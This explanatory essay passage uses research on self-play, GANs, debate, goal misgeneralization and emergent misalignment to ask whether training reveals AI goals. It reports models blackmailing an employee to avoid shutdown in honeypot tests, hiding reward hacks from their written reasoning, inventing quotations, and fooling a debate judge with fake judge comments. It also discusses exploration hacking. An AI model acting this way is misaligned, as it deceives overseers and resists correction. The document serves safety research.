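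By this standard, the model with two possible answers has no goal. It answers once and receives a score, so its answer cannot affect any later situation it faces. A language model that is rewarded for complete answers is a better candidate for having one. Each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and training can favour an early word because of what it makes possible later. Butlin does not count a language model as an agent if it has learned only to predict the next word, since its predictions in training did not affect what it read next.

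Suppose a developer trains one system by reinforcement learning and then trains a second to copy its moves from examples. Both may end up with the same policy, but Butlin says only the first has a goal. So on this account, too, to establish that a system has a goal we need to know what kind of training produced its policy, as well as the policy at which training settles.

Goals in Butlin's sense are also less informative than the motivations that Mallen and Shlegeris want to predict. Butlin says they are not meant to capture what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or the difference between an animal's goal-directed behaviour and its habits. The same training process could produce a reward-seeker, a schemer or a kludge. All three would have the goal of increasing reward in Butlin's sense, but they might behave very differently after training.

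### Whether behaviour adapts to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size may block a pipe, but it will not adapt if someone widens the pipe. A company that sets its price to maximize profit will probably change the price if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price.

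Their simplest example is a mouse standing between two squares on an icy floor. The mouse moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. Choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of reaching the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gives it 30%. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, an agent will start choosing left. A mechanism that always chooses right would have looked just as successful before the change.

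Whether a trained model counts as an agent depends on whether the test allows retraining. If the consequences of its actions change and developers train it again, reinforcement learning will usually produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because its weights no longer change. They make the same distinction for a thermostat. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

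A similar distinction applies to the mothers in Fisher's argument. When mothers inherit fixed sex ratios, only the population together with selection adapts, but a wasp that adjusts the sex ratio of her own offspring adapts by herself.

Butlin, by contrast, thinks that a system whose weights no longer change is still an agent, because its earlier learning continues to explain its actions. Butlin is asking why a system acts as it does, whereas Kenton and colleagues are asking what it would do if its actions had different effects. The second question is more useful to a developer who wants to predict how a released model will behave in new circumstances.

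A language model can sometimes pass the test without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell people that the consequences of their actions have changed, and the same is true of a language model. If a coding model learns from its instructions that a certain test of its code no longer counts, it may write a different program while its weights stay the same. It then resembles the wasp more than the thermostat, but we would still have to find out what the change in behaviour achieves, as we would with the wasp.

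Kenton and colleagues' method can help with this because it separates what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. Suppose a coding model earns reward by passing tests. A researcher could cut the link between tests and reward, make sure the model has this information, and then change what it takes to pass a test. A model that pursued passing tests only as a means to reward should stop adapting to these changes, while one that pursued it for its own sake should continue.

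The conclusion depends on which variables the researcher considers. If the researcher leaves out reward, the method will label passing tests as the model's goal even if the model passes them only to earn reward. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the description is. In one common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed description of this system contains two agents, one that aims to follow the critic's predictions and one that aims to predict accurately, and neither has reward as its own objective, whereas a description of the system as a whole contains a single agent that pursues reward.

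## Training in which a model's reward depends on other models

AI training most resembles the evolution of the sex ratio when a model's reward depends on what other models do or have done. This happens when developers train a model against opponents or its own earlier versions, or on data that earlier versions have affected.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. If the opponent shows heads with probability y, the matcher can expect

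Heads: y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1

Tails: (1 − y) − y = 1 − 2y

The two payoffs are equal only when y is one half. The same reasoning applies to the opponent, so at the only Nash equilibrium both players show heads half the time. The matcher then averages zero with heads, tails or any mix of the two. We can't tell from the payoffs what a given matcher will do, just as we can't tell at Fisher's equilibrium how many sons a given mother will have. A bias lowers the matcher's average payoff only if the opponent responds to it. If the matcher shows heads 80% of the time, it loses 0.6 points a round on average to an opponent who always shows tails.

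The sex ratio returns to 1:1 because sons lose value as they become more common. In matching pennies the correction is indirect. When the matcher shows more heads, heads doesn't immediately become a worse choice for the matcher. The opponent first gains by switching to tails, and only then does the matcher gain by switching too. If both players learn according to the replicator equation, they go round in a cycle:

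| Matcher shows heads | Opponent shows heads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | The opponent shifts towards tails |
| 50% | 20% | The matcher shifts towards tails |
| 20% | 50% | The opponent shifts towards heads |
| 50% | 80% | The matcher shifts towards heads, back to the first row |

Each player's average probability of showing heads approaches 50% over time, although the probability itself doesn't settle there. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves this for a wide class of learning rules in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the matcher's odds of showing heads changes at a rate equal to the payoff for heads minus the payoff for tails. This difference is 2(2y − 1), where y is the other player's probability of showing heads. The matcher's odds return to their starting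 value after a full cycle, so the difference must average zero over the cycle, which means that y averages one half.

If a developer releases the matcher from the first row, it can therefore lose 0.6 points a round to the right opponent, although the average of all its versions is unbeatable. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) points out that averages can converge to an equilibrium even when play is chaotic.

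One player's move frequencies can also match the equilibrium when the players' joint play does not. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which language models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves, always choosing their most probable output, so they could not follow a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, two of the larger models settled into alternating in step with their copies. A player who alternates shows heads half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but one player won all 50 rounds.

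### Self-play and the StarCraft league

In *self-play*, a model trains by playing against itself. The method has produced very strong chess and Go players. However, DeepMind's *AlphaStar*, an October 2019 blog post about a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, explains that a model may forget how to beat its earlier versions and then cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the model trains against a mixture of all its past versions.

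Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general method called policy-space response oracles. It builds up a collection of policies for each player:

1. Start with one policy per player and estimate how the policies score against each other.
2. Choose a mixture of each player's policies, for example one that is an equilibrium among the policies found so far.
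3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player that does as well as possible against the other players' mixtures.
4. Add the new policies to the collection, estimate their scores and return to step 2.

If the method starts with Rock and always uses the equilibrium mixture, it goes through rock-paper-scissors like this:

| Policies so far | Equilibrium mixture | Best response to add |
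|---|---|---|
| Rock | All Rock | Paper |
| Rock, Paper | All Paper | Scissors |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | None does better |

The final mixture is unbeatable, but each policy in it always loses to one of the others. The mixture resembles a population in which half the mothers have only sons and half have only daughters, except that an opponent that knows which policy it faces can exploit that policy.

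A policy trained against an equilibrium mixture may also do badly in situations that the mixture never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every policy in the collection a minimum share of the training games.

AlphaStar's developers extended these ideas to a league of models, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe in detail. All the models began by imitating human games. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for winning, and the system regularly saved frozen copies as new opponents. The models differed mainly in whom they played:

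- **Main agents** played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The rest were mostly against past players that had exposed a weakness.
- **Main exploiters** played against the main agents. Once they beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset them to the imitation stage.
- **League exploiters** played against the whole league's past players, to find strategies that none of them could beat.

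The system chose past opponents more often if the model tended to lose to them. In the simplest version of the rule, the system chooses opponents in proportion to the model's chance of losing to them, so it never chooses one that the model always beats. If the model beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it meets them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games.

Training against past versions made models better at beating them. In a smaller experiment, self-play alone produced a model rated almost as highly as the best alternative, but its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that included past opponents. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824.

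The full league ran for 44 days and created almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues calculated its equilibrium mixture, the combination of players that opponents in the league could exploit least, at each point in training. The mixture gave most weight to recent players, which suggests that the league was progressing instead of cycling. Player 40, for example, joined the mixture when the system created it on day 20. It dropped out five days later, although it had not changed, because newer players were better in every respect.

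DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar: Mastering the real-time strategy game StarCraft II* describes an earlier version that drew its players from the equilibrium mixture of a 14-day league. That version beat two professionals 5–0 each. For the final version, the developers tested the three main agents, each a single network, in anonymous online games. All three ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure whether an opponent who played the same agent repeatedly could learn to exploit it. Drawing players from an equilibrium mixture limits such exploitation, but using a single member of the mixture for every game may not.

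The exploiters also show how easily we can confuse a model's role with its goal. DeepMind included them to help the main agents improve, and compares them to friends who expose a player's flaws. But training rewarded the exploiters for winning, not for improving the main agents, and the main exploiters did worse over time as the main agents grew more robust. We can't infer from DeepMind's reason for including exploiters that any of them aimed to help the main agents.

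### Language models that train on their own tasks

In some recent self-play systems, a language model invents problems in one role and solves them in another. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to write short Python programs and predict their output. In one version, the solver answered each problem 16 times, and each answer's reward was the share of the 16 answers that agreed with it.

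This reward favors common answers over rare ones, the opposite of Fisher's sex ratio argument, in which the rarer sex has the advantage. If ten answers are "4" and six are "5", each "4" earns 0.625 and each "5" earns 0.375, whichever is correct. Training then makes "4" more common until all 16 answers agree. Every answer now earns the maximum reward of 1, so there is nothing left to reinforce, and the model is at a training equilibrium even if its answer is wrong.

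This happened when the system accepted every program the model wrote. Accuracy on test problems fell from about 14% to 0.7%. When the system accepted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to 67%, even though the solver still earned its reward only for agreement. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more for stability than the design of the reward. The same reward rule can therefore lead to very different outcomes.

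Rising rewards in self-play can also hide a decline in skill. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) found that when language models learned to negotiate through self-play, their training reward rose while their win rate against a fixed outside model collapsed.

### Adversarial networks that have no equilibrium

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of two networks that developers train against each other, often to produce images. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates the probability D that each is real. In the original version, training pushes the discriminator to raise, and the generator to lower, the quantity

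V = average of ln D(real) + average of ln(1 − D(generated))

At the predicted end point, the generator's images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator always answers one half. V is then 2 ln ½, or about −1.39. With this discriminator, V would be the same even if the generator produced static. Like a mother at Fisher's equilibrium, the generator would do equally well with any alternative. If its images drifted away from the real ones, its score would get worse only once the discriminator learned to spot the difference.

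Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that some GANs have no such resting point. Their examples use generators that cannot match the data. This is common, because developers often restrict generators to keep training stable. Suppose the real data are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can produce a bell curve with any centre but a standard deviation of at most 1. In another common version of the GAN, the discriminator gives each number a score and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated numbers.

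The closest the generator can get to the real distribution is a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator then scores each number by its distance from 0, because the real numbers are more spread out. Real numbers score 1.6 on average and generated ones 0.8. But the generator can raise its average score to about 10 by moving its centre to 10, which makes its numbers far less realistic. The discriminator will then change its scoring, and the generator will have to move again.

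The proof covers pairs of single networks. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) notes that every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium if players can mix strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. But researchers usually treat GANs as games with infinitely many strategies, to which this guarantee does not apply.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether working GANs had reached an equilibrium. They trained three standard designs on each of two sets of images for 200,000 steps, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. If the networks had been at an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its score against the frozen discriminator. In all six cases its score improved quickly, while its images got much worse. The good images had depended on both networks continuing to change, so a developer could not have explained them by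 assuming that each network was a best response to the other.

### A model that changes its own data

A model can also affect its future training without having an opponent. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of end point. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that result from that other model's use.

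One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose that for a certain group of people, a model predicts that an event has probability ½ + θ, and the prediction influences the event, so that the true probability is

½ + μ + εθ

Here μ is the group's tendency without any prediction, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Let both be 0.2. Retraining on the latest data sets the new θ to 0.2 + 0.2 × the old θ. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The model then predicts a 75% chance of the event, which matches how often it happens.

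The average squared error, however, is lowest when θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. That model predicts 83%, while the event happens only 77% of the time. It is less accurate about the probability, but its exaggerated prediction makes the event more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

Retraining does not find this second model because each round treats the current data as fixed. Similarly, a mother's best response takes the population's sex ratio as given, and the resulting ratio need not be best for the population. Someone who assumed that the retrained model was trying to minimize its error by any means would wrongly expect it to exaggerate.

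Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point close to the optimum if the data change only slightly when the model changes and the measure of error is well behaved. Without such conditions, retraining can fail to converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable point is arbitrarily far from the optimum, and one in which retraining converges to the worst point. Developers may still prefer stability because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, it is easier to verify and the main methods for reaching it require only retraining.

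### What equilibrium claims about debate assume

Some researchers hope to use an equilibrium between models to make AI safer. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), two models argue about a question and a human judge picks the winner. If, as the paper claims, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the best strategy is to argue honestly. The paper describes the resulting agents as ones that "try to tell the truth", but its argument establishes only which statements win. As long as lies lost, a debater that cared only about winning would make the same statements as one that valued honesty.

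The proposal also assumes that training can find approximate equilibria and remain near them. Otherwise, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to dishonest opponents, much as a model trained by self-play forgets how to beat its earlier versions.

A false argument can also be too hard to refute. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors could take impractically long. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater can tell which.

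*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different game to deal with this. A prover, Alice, breaks an argument into smaller claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. A human judges the last step. If one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

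Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of this game. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first, and the other plays a best response to it. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The result assumes that Alice can answer all the smaller claims and that small errors about them cannot overturn the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, flaws in a few of them leave the majority intact.

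The theorem also requires the players to be very close to equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain more than about ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. Here d is the depth of the debate, and ρ measures how much errors in the smaller claims can grow at each step. In the drug example ρ is 4, so to guarantee 90% correct answers in a debate three levels deep, neither player could be able to gain more than 0.00008, although the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Training might give good answers further from equilibrium, but the theorem would not guarantee them.

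The theorem also doesn't show that training gets this close. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria and judging success by Alice's average payoff. But a high payoff is good evidence only if Bob is also playing well, since a weak Bob might let a dishonest Alice score highly.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline the argument a developer would need to show that a model trained through debate is safe to use for AI research inside a company. Its first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do noticeably better with any other policy. They acknowledge that their evidence for this claim is weak. Efficient methods exist for finding equilibria in much simpler Stackelberg games, but nobody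 has shown that ordinary training does so in a debate between large networks.

They are especially concerned about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Rewards might then stop rising even though a better strategy exists. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they count this as evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking. Farnia and Ozdaglar's test of GANs used the same idea.

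Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument does not require a debater to value the truth. Their plan continues debate training during use rather than assuming that a model will keep playing its equilibrium strategy after release, and it covers only settings where a few wrong answers could do little harm. They do not think a developer could make a strong case of this kind yet.

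### A debate experiment with language models

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model through debate on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions as Alice and criticized them as Bob, using the same weights for both roles. A weaker model judged each debate eight times without seeing the correct answer. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

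Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only Alice's solution and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with Bob, but fell without him as the model later learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge.

To test whether training had settled, the researchers matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. They could not rely on the win rate between the current Alice and Bob, which can stay constant while both improve. After about 40% of training, later versions no longer did consistently better, and there was no clear cycling. This is good evidence that the two roles had roughly stopped improving against each other, but a very different opponent might still have beaten either of them.

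The outcome of training also depended on the rules of the game. Without a limit on the length of criticisms, Bob won almost every debate by writing long ones that swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain real errors.

Training largely overrode the instructions the researchers gave each role. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to give correct ones because these won more often. When they told Bob to confirm correct solutions, he learned to look for faults in them because he earned more when the judge rejected the solutions. With a weaker judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. The same weights produced mostly correct solutions in one role and false accusations in the other, so Alice's correct answers were not evidence that the model valued honesty.

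## Experiments on whether training results reveal a model's goals

Researchers can test what a trained model pursues by changing its surroundings, much as they did with the Seychelles warblers. This is easier with a model because they can control the situations it encounters both during and after training.

### Coins, corners and keys

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.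 They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded.

In training, running to the end of the level always led to the coin, so the reward could not favour one aim over the other. Similarly, at Fisher's equilibrium, selection favours neither mothers of sons nor mothers of daughters. The failure became much less common when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. If a network that ignores the coin still runs into it in 55% of those levels, its average reward is 9.91, compared with 10 for a network that always gets the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and that network then found coins anywhere.

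The figure of 55% is realistic. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network with the usual training got 59.13% of randomly placed coins, while a baseline player got 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes a second network that had also trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. It used a different learning method and continued to learn on the new levels, without information about rewards there. This network turned back for the coin in a situation where the first one stayed stuck. So the rewards alone did not determine which aim a network would acquire.

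Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one maze, training rewarded the network for reaching a yellow line. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the network went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

Another game rewarded the player for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, for example, five of the keys were useless, but the network went out of its way to collect all ten before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it had already collected. Collecting keys had been a means to a reward, and the network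 kept doing it when extra keys no longer helped it get one.

These experiments rule out some goals but usually leave several others possible. The CoinRun network might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of moving right. To separate the two, the researchers made the wall permeable. The network went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

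The network was the actor in an actor-critic design, so it had learned from a critic's predictions of reward. Those predictions were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. If the actor had aimed for the highest predictions, it would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. So a description that fitted both the actor and the critic during training failed once the surroundings changed.

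### The same answers under different instructions

With language models, researchers have kept the behaviour in training the same and changed only the circumstances in which it occurs. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding about *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples. When researchers fine-tuned models on answers to programming questions, and those answers contained security flaws nobody had asked for, the models also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

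In the 2025 work, a second group of models learned from the same flawed programs, but the users in these examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. These models did not misbehave more widely in the original tests. Both groups had learned to write the same insecure code, so a developer could not have predicted from their programs in training how they would behave elsewhere.

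In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in the kind of training the company uses for its products. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. A model that learns to do this may also start to misbehave in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misbehavior spread substantially less when the training prompt presented the hacking as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*.

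*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a cruder version. Researchers fine-tuned models on three narrow sets of bad examples, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed almost none of the wider misconduct without the prompt.

A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a rough mathematical explanation of why this works. In this account, when training changes behaviour under one prompt, behaviour under another prompt changes by only a fraction k as much. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of programming tasks, and a prompt that permits cheating raises this to 80%. If every training example contains cheating, training has to raise the rate by 95 percentage points without the prompt, but by only 20 with it. If k is one half, 10 of those 20 points carry over to ordinary prompts, and the model will cheat on 15%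 of ordinary tasks instead of all of them.

The same fraction limits what the model learns about writing good programs. If training under the prompt raises the share of working programs from 40% to 90%, only 25 of those 50 percentage points carry over. The researchers therefore keep their prompts simple so that k doesn't become too small.

On this account, the prompt works because the model has less to learn. It need not have concluded that cheating is wrong except when someone permits it. This matters for what the model does under other prompts, which Dubiński and colleagues investigated. They gave fine-tuned models a set of open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and used other models to judge the answers. Then they changed the prompts to resemble the training examples:

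| Fine-tuning | Bad answers, ordinary prompts | Bad answers, prompts resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users asked for | Near zero | 7.1% |

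In the first three rows, the changed prompt only told the model to write its answer as Python text. In the last row, it mentioned preparing materials for a class. Comparison models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers under either prompt. The models that had seemed harmless in 2025 were therefore harmless only under the prompts researchers had tried. The effect depended on the model, since GPT-4o gave bad answers only 0.3% of the time after the training in the last row.

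In another experiment, models learned from recipes that contained poison only if the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were bad.

The experiment most relevant to individual models used 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the resulting models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual answer format as the 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The ten runs differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. Inoculation failed in one run, which they excluded from further analysis.

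The other nine rarely called themselves Hitler without a prompt, but almost always did with the training prompt. When the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never did and others did up to 90% of the time. Although these models had the same training and behaved much alike on the ordinary test, a developer who had studied only one of them would have badly mispredicted some of the others.

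It is less clear that any of these models had acquired a goal. Many of them also called themselves Hitler when given the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt. A model with a settled goal of playing Hitler when allowed to should not respond this way. A learned association with certain words fits the result better, similar to the rule of thumb about horizontal lines that *Portia* spiders follow.

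In these small experiments, models mostly copied examples that others had written, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate this by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the open-ended questions were then bad, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's wrong answers. Prompts that merely resembled the training prompt no longer had any effect. But training on its own answers did not reliably help a second model, Qwen3-32B.

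### Training on the test and training on advice

Reframing bad behaviour can limit how far it spreads. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) instead studied how to make good behaviour spread further. They used three *honeypots*, fictional situations that tempt a model to do something harmful. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him. The other two tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

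Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which the model did nothing wrong in similar situations, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples by giving the model an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The model did nothing wrong in these examples either, but it explained its ethical reasons more often.

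| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

(A *token* is a word or part of a word.) The second and third rows are the closest comparison. The model takes no harmful action in either set of examples, yet one set worked far better. Knowing only which actions training encouraged would not have been enough to predict this. But the reasons were part of the answers, so the model also had different text to learn from, and its better conduct does not prove that it acted for those reasons.

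The honeypot results also did not predict how models behaved elsewhere. Training on similar temptations did not improve results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misconduct. Training on the advice examples led to better results on those audits, although the user, not the model, faces the dilemma in them. Two models could therefore both do well in the honeypots and still differ in other situations, as happened with two Claude products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on invented honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them.

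Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on good answers to prompts that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misconduct more than training on the same answers without that instruction. This may be because a good answer requires a bigger change when the prompt makes bad behaviour more likely, and a fraction k of that change carries over to other prompts.

The model's starting point also mattered. The researchers think that Claude 4 had too little safety training for situations where it acts on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. When they gave the AI in a honeypot a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more. When they trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They tried this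 partly because training on some of a character's traits might bring out the rest, an effect Anthropic had already seen in a model-auditing exercise.

Even after such training, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. A question about "the model's goal" may therefore have no single answer, because the same weights can behave differently depending on which character the prompt suggests.

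The researchers chose models trained on text collected before Anthropic published the original honeypots, so the models could not recognize them. A model that represents its own training may behave in ways that reflect that information, whereas a mother in Fisher's argument is unaware of the selection that shaped her and cannot adjust her behaviour to influence it.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have found their models' goals. They say their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior in untested situations, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards when training encourages it.

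### Shortcuts that disappear from the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is tempting to look there for their motives. Developers can spoil this evidence by training on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty for reward hacking also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

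- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming less inclined to take shortcuts, although its solutions suggested it was taking more of them.

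The 61% fall in vocabulary does not mean that 61% of the open hacks had disappeared. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did. The reasoning would have mentioned 888 hacks at the start and about 801 of 1,260 at the end, a fall of only 10%, but the number of silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459.

The penalty makes certain words less likely, so it would have had the same effect on a model with no aim of hiding its intentions. To support the claim that this model had learned to hide them, a researcher would need to show that it finds new ways to avoid detection when the old ones stop working.

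### Measuring goals from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to replace judgements like these with a measurement. Langosco and colleagues used one that compares two explanations of a system's movements. On the first, the system is an agent heading for some goal, and on the second it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule. For a path τ, the probability on the agent explanation is

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | goal R) × p(R)

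where the sum covers every goal on a list and p(R) is the probability given to each goal beforehand. The researchers applied this to a small grid in which the possible goals were the squares. Each system had first learned to reach a goal in a fixed place. In the table, a lower number means that the explanation makes the path more probable:

| Behaviour after the change | −ln p, agent | −ln p, device | Probability that it is an agent |
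|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |

In the second row, the path is several million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The method can also identify the square the system seems to be heading for. It therefore succeeded in finding an individual system's goal without information about the reward.

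The method worked because the goal had been moved and the list of possible goals was short. On the original grid, a system that heads for the goal takes the same path as one that heads for the square where the goal sits. The researchers concede that a useful list is usually hard to draw up, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

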